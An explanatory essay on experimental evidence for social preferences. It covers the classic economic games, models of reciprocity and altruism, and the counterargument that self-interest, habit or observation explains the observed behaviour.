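# Evidence that people care about others' welfare, and the economic models built on it

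## Definitions and the experimental games

Social preferences are preferences in which another person's payoff or welfare affects one's own utility, positively or negatively. The term comes from economics, where most theory has long assumed that people care only about the money and goods they receive themselves. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006) lists Adam Smith, Gary Becker, Kenneth Arrow, Paul Samuelson and Amartya Sen among those who pointed out that people often care about the well-being of others. Most economists still assumed self-interest, and for some decades laboratory experiments seemed to support them. In the 1950s, Vernon Smith found that people trading a uniform good in an experimental market quickly settle on the price that theory predicts for purely self-interested traders, and hundreds of later experiments produced the same result.

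Confidence in that assumption weakened in the 1980s, when experimenters turned from markets to two-person bargaining and small-group cooperation. Many participants gave up money to help or hurt a stranger. Most later debate about altruism, fairness and reciprocity refers back to a handful of these experiments.

### What a utility function contains

A utility function represents a person's preferences by giving every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Maximising utility therefore means choosing what one most prefers. The numbers need not measure pleasure or anything else that happens inside the person.

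Let πᵢ be the material payoff of person i, meaning the money or goods that i ends up with, and let πⱼ be that of another person, j. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, define a self-interested person as one whose utility, Uᵢ(πᵢ), depends only on their own payoff. The utility of a person with social preferences, Uᵢ(πᵢ, πⱼ), also depends on j's payoff, so a change in πⱼ can raise or lower i's utility even when πᵢ stays the same. Person i will give up some money to benefit j if i's utility rises with πⱼ, and to harm j if it falls with πⱼ.

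Suppose Ann can have $10 while Ben gets nothing, or $8 while Ben gets $6. If her utility is her own payoff, it is 10 for the first option and 8 for the second, so she takes the $10. If she values each dollar Ben gets at half a dollar of her own, her utility is 10 for the first option and 8 + 3 = 11 for the second, so she gives up $2 so that Ben can have $6. Ann maximises her utility in both cases, but she is selfish only in the first.

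"People maximise utility" therefore means that each person's choices follow a consistent ranking, whatever that ranking is about. That people are selfish is a further claim about what the utility function contains, and it can be false of perfectly rational people. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Why Social Preferences Matter*, find it odd that economists allow people to differ in their tastes for apples and bananas, or for safe and hazardous jobs, but assume that everyone has the same preferences about other people.

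Economics has had a strong convention against explaining puzzles by changing the assumed preferences. The reason is respectable. If a theorist may put anything into the utility function, any behaviour counts as "utility-maximising" and the theory explains nothing. Fehr and Schmidt think the convention made sense while nobody could examine preferences rigorously, but is no longer justified because experiments now make that possible. That seems right only to the extent that experiments can distinguish one preference from another, which is harder than showing that pure self-interest fails to explain behaviour.

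Concern for another's payoff counts as a social preference only if the person cares about that payoff for its own sake. A shopkeeper who treats customers well so that they will return may still have utility Uᵢ(πᵢ), which depends only on his own payoff. Most kindness in daily life could in principle have this kind of motive, and the experiments try to rule it out.

### The games

An experimenter can control what each participant earns after each combination of choices, but not what the participants want. Fehr and Charness (2023) remark in *Social Preferences*, an earlier version of their survey, that the experiments are therefore not strictly games in the sense of game theory, since a full description of a game includes the players' preferences. The "self-interested prediction" for a game is therefore what would happen if each player's utility were just his or her own payoff. When people depart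 from this prediction, that assumption may be wrong even if the rest of game theory is right.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum, say $10, decides how much to give to a recipient who has no say in the matter, and keeps the rest. A self-interested dictator would give nothing, but according to Fehr and Charness, dictators give about 20 per cent on average. Fehr and Schmidt report that the most common choices are to give nothing and to give exactly half, so the average is a poor guide to what any one dictator does.

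In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests a division of the $10, and a responder can accept or veto it. Both are paid accordingly if the responder accepts, and both get nothing otherwise. Game theorists find the self-interested prediction by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move to the first. Offers here are in whole dollars.

1. The responder moves last. Faced with an offer of $1, she can have $1 by accepting or $0 by rejecting, so she accepts. The same holds for $2, $3 and every larger offer. Only at an offer of $0 does she have nothing to lose by refusing.
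2. The proposer, who knows this, compares what he would keep: $5 after offering $5, $8 after offering $2, $9 after offering $1. He offers $1 and keeps $9. (He could try $0, but a responder who is indifferent might refuse.)

The result is the game's subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of plans in which each player does the best they can at every point the game could reach. It depends on both players being rational and caring only about their own money, and on the proposer knowing this about the responder. Real proposers behave quite differently. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40.4 per cent of the sum. Responders rejected only 16.2 per cent of offers, because most offers are fairly generous. When the offer is under 20 per cent of the sum, Fehr and Schmidt put the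 chance of rejection at 40 to 60 per cent.

Those rejections make the proposer's generosity hard to interpret. If responders refuse $1 half the time, offering it earns the proposer $4.50 on average, while an equal split, which the responder is sure to accept, earns $5. A selfish proposer who expected such refusals would offer half. Self-interest can't explain the rejections themselves, because the offer is already made when the responder decides, and rejecting it can only cost her money.

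Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the trust game in 1995. Both players start with $10. The investor sends any part of her $10 to the trustee, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The trustee then decides how much to return. If the investor sends y and the trustee returns z, the investor ends with 10 − y + z and the trustee with 10 + 3y − z. If she sends $5 and gets $7 back, for example, she ends with $12 and the trustee with $18. A self-interested trustee returns nothing, so a self-interested investor who foresees this sends nothing. Each then finishes with $10, although they would have had $40 between them if she had sent it all.

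In the original experiment, as summarised in EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of 32 investors sent something, and the average was $5.16. Of the 28 trustees whose investors had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and another 12 returned more than the investor had sent. In a German study with a representative sample, cited by Fehr and Schmidt, 79 per cent of trustees sent money back. Across experiments in developed countries, trustees return about as much as the investor sent, so investors who trust a stranger roughly break even. The game is now a standard research tool, and Johnson and Mislin's *Trust games* (2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants.

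The gift exchange game is a simplified employment contract. An employer offers a wage w, and a worker who accepts it then chooses an effort level e, which the contract does not enforce. In the version Fehr and Fischbacher describe, the employer earns ve − w, where v is the value of a unit of effort, and the worker earns w − c(e), where c(e) is the cost of that effort. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of effort is worth $10 to the employer, that one, two or three units cost the worker $0, $2 or $5, and that the lowest possible wage is $1. Extra effort only lowers the worker's earnings once the wage is set, so a self-interested worker supplies one unit whatever the wage. An employer who expects this offers $1, so the employer earns $9 and the worker earns $1. With a wage of $12 and three units of effort, they would earn $18 and $7. But if the worker accepted $12 and supplied only one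 unit, the employer would lose $2.

Workers in laboratory experiments put in more effort on average when the wage is higher. Often about 40 per cent of them, and sometimes more than half, respond to better pay in this way, while a substantial fraction do the minimum whatever the wage.

Linear public goods games extend the problem to a group. In the version of Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, four players each hold 20 tokens and decide privately how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever contributed it. If g₁ to g₄ are the contributions, player 1 earns

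π₁ = 20 − g₁ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄).

A contributed token costs its owner 1 and brings her back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. Player 1's earnings in the extreme cases are these:

| | Player 1 keeps all 20 | Player 1 contributes all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The other three contribute nothing | 20 | 8 |
| The other three contribute everything | 44 | 32 |

Contributing everything costs player 1 twelve tokens in either row, so a self-interested player contributes nothing regardless of what the others do. If all four players do this, each earns 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would each earn by contributing everything. In general, individual and group interests conflict whenever the return per token to each player is below 1 and that return times the number of players is above 1 (Suchon and Théroude, 2025, *Cooperation across the inequality divide*).

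Fischbacher and colleagues had 44 students in Zurich play this game once, after each had answered ten control questions on how the payoffs worked. The students contributed 6.7 tokens on average, or 33.5 per cent. Contributions usually decline when the same people play round after round. In *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, Zelmer (2003) combined 27 studies and found that groups contribute more when each token brings a higher return to each member.

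The third-party punishment game adds a bystander. Player A has 100 tokens and may transfer some to player B, who has none. Player C has 50 tokens, sees how much A transfers, and can then spend tokens to punish A. Each token C spends takes three from A. Punishing costs C money and brings him none, so a self-interested C never does it, and a self-interested A who knows this gives nothing. In the experiment that Fehr and Schmidt describe, roughly 60 per cent of bystanders punished when A gave less than half. An A who gave nothing lost 42 tokens on average but still kept 58, more than the 50 he would have had after an equal split.

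### Real money, single encounters, anonymity

Most of these experiments share three features. Participants' decisions determine how much cash they take home, because a hypothetical offer to share $10 costs them nothing. They meet each partner only once, because people who will meet again can gain by returning favours and punishing slights. And they do not learn who their partners are, so nobody can be rewarded, admired or resented after the session for what they chose. Some experimenters also ensure that they themselves cannot link a decision to a person. The trust game experiment that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) report in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* was "double-blind" in this sense. They designed it to exclude reputations formed in repeated play, binding commitments made in advance, and threats of punishment.

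Field evidence rarely separates concern for others from self-interest. An employer who pays above the going rate may be fair-minded or may want to keep good staff, and a sceptic can always explain apparent fairness as self-interest within a long relationship. Fehr and Charness hold that anonymous, one-shot experiments rule out expected future benefits and reputation "with certainty". That is true of the payoffs, but it is disputed whether participants fully grasp that nobody will ever know what they did, or whether they carry over habits from daily life, where people usually do find out. Participants may also still act to protect their opinion of themselves, since they know what they chose.

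Fehr and Charness acknowledge that anonymity may also remove important parts of social relations, along with any effect those relations have on people's preferences. Fehr and Fischbacher argue that anonymity is an unfavourable setting for reciprocity, so reciprocity that appears there should be even more common among people who know each other. That is plausible, but a gift of 20 per cent to an unseen stranger in a laboratory is not an estimate of how much people give to neighbours or to charity.

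### From the choice to the motive

In each of these games, at least one player has an option that plainly earns her the most money. Fehr and Schmidt justify the method by arguing that when the selfish option is obvious, a player who passes it up does so deliberately, so one can begin to infer her motives. But her choice alone shows only that something besides her own payoff mattered to her. A dictator who gives away $5 of her $10 may care about the recipient's welfare, dislike having more than someone else for no reason, follow a rule that one shares windfalls, enjoy giving, or want to think of herself as fair. Any of these motives could produce the same $5 transfer. Similarly, a responder who refuses $1 may object to the unequal split, want to hit back at a stingy proposer, or be protecting her pride. When the bystander in the punishment game punishes someone, revenge and pride are less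 likely explanations because nobody has slighted him.

Comparing games helps separate the motives for giving. Without the responder's veto, the ultimatum game becomes a dictator game, in which average transfers are about half as large. Fear of rejection therefore explains part of what proposers offer, but it cannot explain what dictators give. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-analysed the dictator experiments collected in Engel's *Dictator games* (2011) and found that dictators give less when they can also take money from the recipient. They can still make every gift they could make before, so a stable wish for the recipient to have more money does not easily explain the drop.

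Choices that look selfish are no easier to interpret. In one variant of the ultimatum game, a single proposer makes an offer to several responders at once, and if more than one accepts, chance decides which of them gets the money. If everyone is self-interested, the proposer should again make a minimal offer and every responder should accept it. Behaviour is much closer to this prediction than in the standard game, with Fehr and Charness reporting much more unequal offers and far fewer rejections. In the reverse arrangement, several proposers compete for one responder, and they bid away nearly everything, as self-interested proposers should. Fehr and Schmidt argue that this kind of competition can make it impossible for any one person to bring about a fair outcome, however much she wants to. A responder who accepts $1 out of $10 alongside four rivals may not care about fairness at all, or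 she may expect one of the other four to take the money if she refuses.

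## What Fehr and Gächter and Sobel concluded from the evidence

In *Fairness and Retaliation*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) concluded from such experiments that many people are reciprocal. Such people respond more kindly to friendly acts and more nastily to hostile ones than self-interest would lead them to, even when responding costs them money and can bring them no later benefit. The paper calls the kind response positive reciprocity and the hostile one negative reciprocity.

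Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, defines intrinsic reciprocity as a preference for repaying kindness or unkindness, even when doing so brings no later reward. It differs from altruism because an altruist is kind whatever the other person has done. An altruistic worker would put in extra effort for a stingy employer as well as for a generous one. It also differs from what Sobel calls instrumental reciprocity, such as the kindness of a shopkeeper who wants his customers to return.

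In the studies that Fehr and Gächter collected, between 40 and 66 per cent of participants reciprocated in single encounters, while 20 to 30 per cent behaved completely selfishly. People reciprocated even when the sums were large. In a Moscow experiment by Fehr and Elena Tougareva, participants earned an average of ten weeks' income in two hours and still reciprocated strongly.

The paper's main claim is that when selfish and reciprocal people deal with each other, a few selfish people can lead everyone to act selfishly, or a few reciprocal people can make it worthwhile for selfish ones to cooperate, depending on the rules.

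### A labour market in the laboratory

The leading case is a gift exchange experiment that Fehr, Gächter and Georg Kirchsteiger published in 1997. Six employers faced eight workers, and each employer could hire only one. An employer offered a wage and named the effort she wanted. Workers could choose any effort from 1, which cost them nothing, to 10, and each unit was worth 10 to the employer. Because there were more workers than jobs, selfish employers could have kept wages very low.

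Employers instead asked for an effort of 7 on average, and offered wages that would have given the worker 44 per cent of the pair's joint earnings. Workers supplied an average effort of 4.4. In 83 per cent of cases they did less than the employer had asked, but in about three quarters of those cases they still did more than the minimum.

A second version let employers respond once they had seen the worker's effort. Each token an employer spent raised or lowered the worker's income by 2.5 tokens. Employers punished 68 per cent of the workers who fell short and rewarded 70 per cent of those who did more than they had to. Selfish employers would have spent nothing, and the option would have made no difference. The employers' willingness to reciprocate gave even selfish workers a reason to work hard. The share of workers who fell short dropped from 83 to 26 per cent, and 38 per cent did more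 than the employer had asked. Total earnings rose by 40 per cent, even after subtracting the income that punishments destroyed.

Competition for jobs did not undo the effect. Fehr and Armin Falk (1999) set up a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both call out prices, with eight firms and twelve workers. Taking a job cost a worker 20, so competition should have pushed the wage down to about 20, and it did when the experimenter fixed the level of effort. When workers could choose their own effort, firms were reluctant to hire those who offered to work for less, because well-paid workers did enough extra work to raise profits. From the fourth round on, wages moved further from 20. This is strong evidence for the claim about rules, because the two markets differed only in whether a badly paid worker could respond by working less.

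The link between wages and effort is less informative about motives. If an employer in the 1997 experiment pays 40 and the worker chooses an effort of 1, the employer loses 30 while the worker keeps 40. The worker may choose a higher effort out of gratitude, or because she dislikes being so far ahead. Fehr and Charness now think, partly because of experiments with randomly set wages, that discomfort at being ahead explains much of the laboratory result.

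### Punishing people who do not contribute

Fehr and Gächter also ran a public goods game with the same payoffs as Fischbacher and colleagues' game. In some sessions they added a second stage, in which players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce one another's incomes. In the paper's illustration, taking three tokens from someone costs the punisher one. A player who contributes nothing instead of all 20 tokens gains 12, so the other three can cancel her gain by spending four tokens in total. A selfish player would not spend any, so if everyone were selfish the second stage would change nothing.

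In the "perfect stranger" version, 24 people formed new groups of four in each of six rounds, and nobody met anyone twice. In the "partner" version, the same four people played ten rounds together. Without punishment, contributions fell very low in both versions, and by the sixth round 79 per cent of the strangers contributed nothing. With punishment, strangers kept contributions fairly high, and partners still contributed 90 per cent of their tokens in the final round.

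Players lost more income to punishment the further their contributions fell below the average of the others. This pattern was almost the same among strangers, who could gain nothing later from punishing, as among partners.

The 79 per cent who contributed nothing far exceed the 20 to 30 per cent who behave selfishly in other games. Fehr and Gächter attribute the gap to reciprocal players who stop contributing when others do, since withholding money is their only way to retaliate. This is plausible, but the game without punishment cannot confirm it because, as they acknowledge, a reciprocal player who has stopped contributing behaves exactly like a selfish one.

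Fehr and Gächter think the game's most important application is to social norms. They define a norm as a regular pattern of behaviour that rests on a shared belief about how people ought to act, and that people enforce with informal sanctions. Scolding or shunning those who break a norm leaves the enforcer worse off, but reciprocal people are willing to do it. People can also enforce bad norms this way, as when workmates put pressure on a colleague who works too fast.

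### Incentives that reduce effort

If workers repay good wages with extra effort, a penalty for shirking might add to that effort or replace it. To find out which, Fehr and Gächter let employers in the laboratory labour market include a fine in the contract. A worker who did less than the contract specified had a one-in-three chance of being fined. They set the maximum fine so that a selfish, risk-neutral worker would choose an effort of 4 instead of 1.

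Workers did less under contracts with fines than under contracts without them, except when the offer paid little more than the cost of the effort requested. Employers and workers earned less in total, but employers' profits rose because most employers threatened the maximum fine and paid lower wages.

Employers earned more by promising bonuses than by threatening fines in an experiment by Fehr, Alexander Klein and Klaus Schmidt. They chose between a contract with a fine and one that promised a bonus they were free not to pay. If everyone is selfish, the promise is worthless and the fine is the better choice. Employers chose the bonus contract 88 per cent of the time. Average effort was 5.2 under bonus contracts and 2.1 under fines, and employers earned an average of 26 tokens with bonus contracts and lost 9 with fines. The fine contract included a fixed cost of 10 tokens for checking effort,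 but even without it employers would have earned only about 1. Many employers paid the bonus, and they paid more to workers who had worked harder.

Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2025), in *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, revisited the question in eight new gift exchange experiments. Workers chose an effort level from 1 to 20. Each unit was worth 35 to the employer, and each unit above the first cost the worker 7. Employers could attach a fine or bonus of up to 80. The maximum was enough to make an effort of 12 worthwhile for a selfish worker (cost 77) but not 13 (cost 84), so any effort above 12 had to be voluntary.

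When the fine or bonus was large enough to make the requested effort worthwhile, workers did no more than a selfish person would. In later rounds without incentives, they also did less than people who had never faced incentives. These experiments indicate that effort fell mostly because employers paid less, since workers responded to any given wage much as before. Fehr and Gächter had instead stressed that threats create a hostile atmosphere and spoil goodwill.

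### Paul and Marsha

Sobel is more concerned with what kind of theory could explain such behaviour than with markets. He starts by imagining Paul, a senior executive whose boss, Marsha, dismisses him after more than ten years at a company when business turns bad. On his last day Paul destroys vital documents, and he goes on sabotaging computer files until the company catches him six months later. The sabotage takes time, earns him nothing and could bring criminal penalties. Sobel considers six explanations for it.

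| Explanation | Why Paul does it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Income maximisation | He hopes to get his job back or be paid to stop | It is hard to see how the sabotage would pay |
| Interdependent preferences | He is better off, by his own lights, when Marsha has less money | He did nothing until she dismissed him |
| Broader consumption goods | He gains something money does not buy, such as honour, or enjoys sabotage itself | If he enjoys sabotage, he should also do it after resigning |
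| Intrinsic reciprocity | Marsha treated him unfairly, and he now wants to hurt her | The theory must specify which acts count as unfair |
| Commitment | The threat of revenge makes firms reluctant to dismiss people | After the dismissal, he gains nothing by carrying out the threat |
| Repeated games | Punishing Marsha brings him later rewards | The rewards probably have to come from others, such as friends or future employers |

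A determined theorist can explain away most of these difficulties. Someone who favours interdependent preferences, for example, can say that Paul always wished Marsha ill but feared losing his job. Poverty may also have made him more willing to hurt her, but this explanation requires that dismissal left him poorer than resigning would have. Sobel sets aside commitment as an explanation because it requires Paul to carry out a plan that is no longer in his interest.

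The explanations imply different behavior. If Paul punishes Marsha to gain later rewards, he has less reason to do it as he nears retirement, and other people need to know that he was responsible. If he wants to retaliate for an injury, his age should not matter, and he gains nothing from being known as the saboteur. He should be less inclined to punish her if she had no choice, or if she warned him and rewarded his service before he left. If he dislikes her having money, he should do less damage when she is plainly losing money too.

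How Marsha should respond depends on Paul's motive. If he is looking for future rewards, she can deter him by changing what he stands to gain or lose after he leaves. If the problem is resentment, she needs to treat people differently while they still work for her.

### Stable preferences and preferences that shift

The simplest way to bring another person into a utility function is to add that person's payoff with a weight, λ:

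Uᵢ = πᵢ + λπⱼ.

A positive λ represents altruism and a negative λ represents spite. Sobel shows how much a constant weight can explain in the ultimatum game. Suppose the sum is 1, the proposer offers s, and the responder's λ is −¼. Accepting gives her a utility of s − ¼(1 − s), and rejecting gives her 0, so she rejects any offer below one fifth. This resembles real behaviour, but the same person would never give anything away in a dictator game, where many people do.

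A theorist can fix this by making λ positive when a person is ahead and negative when she is behind. Her preferences are still stable, because she always ranks the same pair of payoffs in the same way. Sobel's next example is a problem for any theory in which people care only about payoffs. In one ultimatum game the proposer can offer only an 80–20 or a 20–80 split. In another he can also offer 50–50. In both games, a responder who receives the 80–20 offer chooses between 20 for herself with 80 for him and nothing for either. If she cares only about payoffs and strictly prefers one of these outcomes, she must answer the same way in both games. Sobel expected more rejections when the proposer could have offered an equal split, and experiments have found this.

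To allow for this, λ must depend on more than the payoffs. In the models Sobel groups under intrinsic reciprocity, λ depends on the whole game, including the options the other player turned down, and on what each player expects of the other. It rises when the other player seems kind and can turn negative when he seems unkind. Sobel considers it logically possible, but "hardly useful", to keep preferences stable instead by including the proposer's rejected options in the description of the outcome.

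Sobel acknowledges that this flexibility has drawbacks. Theorists had proposed several formulas for λ, all with some intuitive appeal, but nobody had worked out which observable features of behaviour should determine the weight. There can also be several equilibria. For example, two people who expect hostility from each other may both act on that expectation and so confirm it, even though they could have got on well if they had expected kindness.

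### Models, approaches and the stock objections

Sobel writes, "Rejecting a model is easy, rejecting an approach is nearly impossible." He uses "approach" to mean a family of models that share a basic mechanism, such as repeated games or intrinsic reciprocity. An experiment can refute one model, but supporters of the approach can usually construct another that fits the results.

This applies to theories of self-interest as much as to the alternatives. According to the folk theorem of repeated games, if selfish and patient people interact forever, almost any pattern of behaviour can be an equilibrium. It also applies to theories that look like opposites. George Stigler and Gary Becker, of the Chicago school, assume that people use market goods to produce the things they really want. George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton assume that people want to live up to an identity. Sobel shows that both theories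 have the same mathematical form and are compatible with exactly the same observations, although they would lead researchers to look for different things.

Evidence can contradict more specific models, as Sobel's discussion of charity shows. Suppose other people start giving more. Someone who cares only about how much the poor receive should then give less. Someone who enjoys the act of giving should give the same as before, and someone who reciprocates should give more. The studies Sobel cites find that people give more when others do, which counts against the simplest versions of the first two models.

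Sobel then answers seven common objections. The most serious is that a theorist who can add terms to the utility function can explain anything. Sobel replies that this confuses the general approach with the specific models within it. A formula with fixed parameters makes predictions that can fail, and he argues that economists should try to cover many situations with a few such formulas. This answers the objection only if researchers don't choose new parameters for every game, and Sobel calls for experiments on whether people's preferences are stable across games and roles.

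Some economists say assuming self-interest keeps theorists disciplined. Sobel answers that discipline comes from good scientific practice, and that economists already change their assumptions about preferences when they study gambling or insurance. Critics also complain that the new models give no definite answers, and he replies that standard theory often allows many equilibria too. The new models may also require people to do a lot of reasoning, but standard theory assumes no limit to people's ability to calculate.

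Another objection is that evolution would have eliminated everyone but the selfish. Sobel thinks the models supporting this claim rest on strong assumptions. He grants that standard theory works well in many markets but, like Fehr and Schmidt, does not take this as proof that the people trading in them are selfish.

Sobel sees an overwhelming case for reciprocity as an instrumental motive and strong evidence that it is also part of people's preferences. He thinks the evidence on preferences falls short of proof but justifies further work on the models.

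### What changed by 2025

Fehr and Gächter want economists to change their predictions about wages, contracts and norms, while Sobel wants them to consider a wider range of theories. Fehr and Gächter also use the word "reciprocity" differently from Sobel. They apply it to any costly response in kind, whether the cause is a concern for equity, a reaction to intentions or something else. Sobel's intrinsic reciprocity is one particular cause of such responses. The figure of 40 to 66 per cent is therefore the share of people who behave reciprocally, not an estimate of how many have the preferences Sobel describes.

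In the final, 2025 version of their survey, Fehr and Charness conclude that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference. In the broad population samples they review, 5 to about 33 per cent of people behave selfishly or mostly selfishly, depending on the country and the method. They are more cautious about reciprocity than Fehr and Gächter were. They find abundant evidence that people repay unkindness, but the evidence that people repay kindness comes from only some settings.

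The claim that most people have social preferences leaves open which ones they have. Some sceptics still attribute the behaviour to self-interest, combined with habit, error or hopes of later gain. Those who accept that people care about others variously explain the behaviour by altruism, a concern for how payoffs are distributed, intrinsic reciprocity, guilt at disappointing what others expect, warm glow, social norms, moral duty and the wish to look good to others or to oneself.

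## The case that self-interest explains the behaviour, and the tests of it

Sceptics about social preferences can accept that people are often kind. In ordinary life, kindness tends to benefit the person who shows it, because people who deal with each other once will probably do so again. People used to this may give money to a stranger in a laboratory without caring how the stranger fares. Participants may also misunderstand the games, or want to make a good impression on the experimenter.

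### Why kindness pays when people meet again

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns $6 if both cooperate and $2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $10 and the other player earns nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested people who play once will both defect.

Now suppose they play round after round with no fixed end, and each values a dollar in the next round at δ dollars today. This δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient people. Both players follow a "grim trigger" strategy: they cooperate until somebody defects, and then defect forever. A player who always cooperates earns

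6 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 6/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now earns $10 once and $2 in every later round:

10 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating pays at least as well when 6 ≥ 10(1 − δ) + 2δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ ½.

| Discount factor δ | Value of cooperating forever | Value of defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $7.50 | $10.50 |
| 0.5 | $12 | $12 |
| 0.9 | $60 | $28 |

More generally, let T be the payoff from defecting alone, R the payoff when both cooperate and P the payoff when both defect. Selfish players can then sustain cooperation if

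δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Cooperation requires more patience when the temptation to defect is greater. If defecting alone paid $20 instead of $10, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 14/18, or about 0.78.

The discount factor can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. A threshold of ½ then means that cooperation is just worthwhile when a coin toss decides after each round whether to play another, which gives two rounds on average. If both players instead know which round is the last, they will defect in it because they have no future cooperation to protect. They then have none to protect in the round before it either, and so on back to the first round.

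Sobel thinks repeated games explain a great deal but points out cases that don't fit easily. Selfish people should stop cooperating as a relationship nears its end, yet some employees work hard until they retire, and families care for dying relatives. Punishing a defector can also hurt the punisher. In the theory, people punish anyway because others would punish them if they didn't, and still others must be ready to punish anyone who fails to enforce this. Sobel finds it more direct, and perhaps more convincing, to suppose that people get satisfaction from hurting those who have hurt them.

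In a single anonymous encounter there is no next round, so δ is zero. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, suggest that people may recognise the difference between single and repeated games but still expect some chance of a future encounter. With the payoffs above, however, this would explain a selfish player's behaviour only if the player thought another round was at least 50% likely. Critics therefore have a stronger case if they argue that participants act from habit, without calculating.

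### Habits from everyday life

The game theorist Ken Binmore has defended the self-interest explanation for decades. Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006), in *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*, argue that people who meet a new game in the laboratory follow whatever social norm the instructions bring to mind, rather than maximising any utility function, selfish or unselfish. Such norms last because they work well in the repeated dealings of everyday life, and people give them up in the laboratory only if they have time and reason to learn something better.

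In this account, self-interest explains why a norm survives, but people who follow the norm may have other motives. Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, illustrates this with Binmore's example of a shopkeeper who hands over sweets after a small boy has paid for them. The shopkeeper may sincerely say that he does it because it is right. Binmore argues that if shopkeepers could get rich by cheating children, they would become less honest over time. The claim is limited, because it allows that the shopkeeper would be honest today even if he could get away with cheating.

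People seem to bring everyday norms into experiments. Levitt and List cite Joseph Henrich and colleagues, who ran the same games in 15 small-scale societies. The Orma of Kenya recognised the public goods game as similar to *harambee*, a collection that households make for a new road or school, and gave generously. In another experiment, people defected at very different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether the experimenter called it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game.

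If people cooperated only out of habit, they would cooperate equally with partners they will meet again and with those they won't. Levitt and List report a review by James Andreoni and Rachel Croson of 15 studies that compared fixed groups with groups that changed every round. Fixed groups cooperated more in six studies, changing groups cooperated more in five, and four found no difference. But Fehr and Fischbacher found that responders in bargaining games react strongly to the chance to acquire a reputation, which suggests that people can tell the situations apart when the difference is plain.

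A more direct test is to hurry people. If cooperation is a habit that reflection can correct, people with less time to think should cooperate more. David Rand and colleagues reported strong evidence for this in 2012, and hundreds of related papers followed. But in 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication by 21 laboratories that found almost no difference in cooperation between people told to decide quickly and people told to wait. This does not refute Binmore, because he expects people to learn by trial and error over many rounds, not from a few more seconds of thought.

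### What practice changes

Binmore and Swierzbinski want to know how people behave once they are practised and have enough money at stake to care. In public goods games, beginners cooperate a little more than half the time, but about 90 per cent of experienced players defect. The ultimatum game seems to be an exception, because offers stay generous and responders go on rejecting low ones.

Andreozzi explains Binmore's answer with a version of the game played for four euros. A proposer can make a high offer, which gives each player €2, or a low offer, which leaves €3 for the proposer and €1 for the responder. Suppose 90 per cent of proposers make high offers, and 90 per cent of responders would reject a low one. A proposer who switches to a low offer earns 0.1 × €3 = €0.30 on average instead of €2. A responder who starts accepting low offers gains €1 in the one game in ten where she receives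 one, an average of €0.10 per game.

Proposers lose €1.70 by abandoning fair offers, while responders gain almost nothing by learning to accept less. As long as more than a third of responders would reject a low offer, a high offer earns the proposer more. Low offers can therefore disappear before responders learn to accept them. Once nobody makes low offers, responders lose nothing by being willing to reject them.

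Learning can be extremely slow in such a case, yet experimenters often consider ten rounds plenty. Binmore and Swierzbinski describe a computer simulation in which proposers dividing $40 started by offering about $33. Offers took some 5,000 rounds to move far from that figure and eventually settled at $10.

The argument shows that generous offers and a readiness to reject can persist among people who learn only from their earnings. It explains an actual rejection less well, because a responder offered $1 can see without practice that refusing it will cost her $1. Binmore has to say that she is following a norm at her own expense, which is close to his opponents' view.

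He and Swierzbinski make a similar argument about punishment in public goods games. If everyone punishes only the player who contributes least, they can share the cost, and nobody wants to be that player. In Fehr and Gächter's groups of four, an effective punishment would cost each of the other players only one and a third tokens. A very slight taste for punishing free riders might then be enough to keep everyone contributing.

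Those who explain gift exchange by self-interest suppose that a few workers and employers always treat each other well until they see somebody break the pattern. Selfish players then have a reason to imitate them until near the end, because one breach could ruin the arrangement for everybody. In an experiment by Fehr and colleagues, 16 of 26 workers put in the minimum effort in the tenth and last round, as this explanation predicts. The other ten did more, although they had nothing left to gain.

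The dispute has been heated. *Blaming the Messenger* (Eckel and Gintis, 2009) rejects as untenable the interpretation of the evidence that Binmore presented in a critique with Avner Shaked.

### Giving under observation

Levitt and List have a different worry, which is that laboratories make people behave better than they otherwise would. They write a person's utility as

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

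Here a is the action, and W is what the person gains from its effect on her wealth. M, the moral cost or benefit of the action, depends on the stakes v, the strength n of any social norm against the action, and the degree of scrutiny s.

Suppose a player in a dictator game can keep $10 or share it equally. She would give up as much as $6 to avoid feeling bad about keeping it all if someone is watching, but only $3 if nobody is. Sharing costs her $5, so she shares when watched and keeps everything when alone. An experimenter who sees only what she does when watched would overestimate her generosity.

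This is not strictly a theory of self-interest, since M can include concern for other people. Levitt and List accept that social preferences exist and question whether laboratories measure them well. Participants know that someone is recording their choices. The psychologist Martin Orne wrote in 1962 that people will go along with almost any request once they hear that it is part of an experiment. Those who volunteer may also be unusually cooperative, although Fehr and List found that chief executives in Costa Rica were more trusting and more trustworthy than students there. (The sums may simply have been too small for the executives to care about.)

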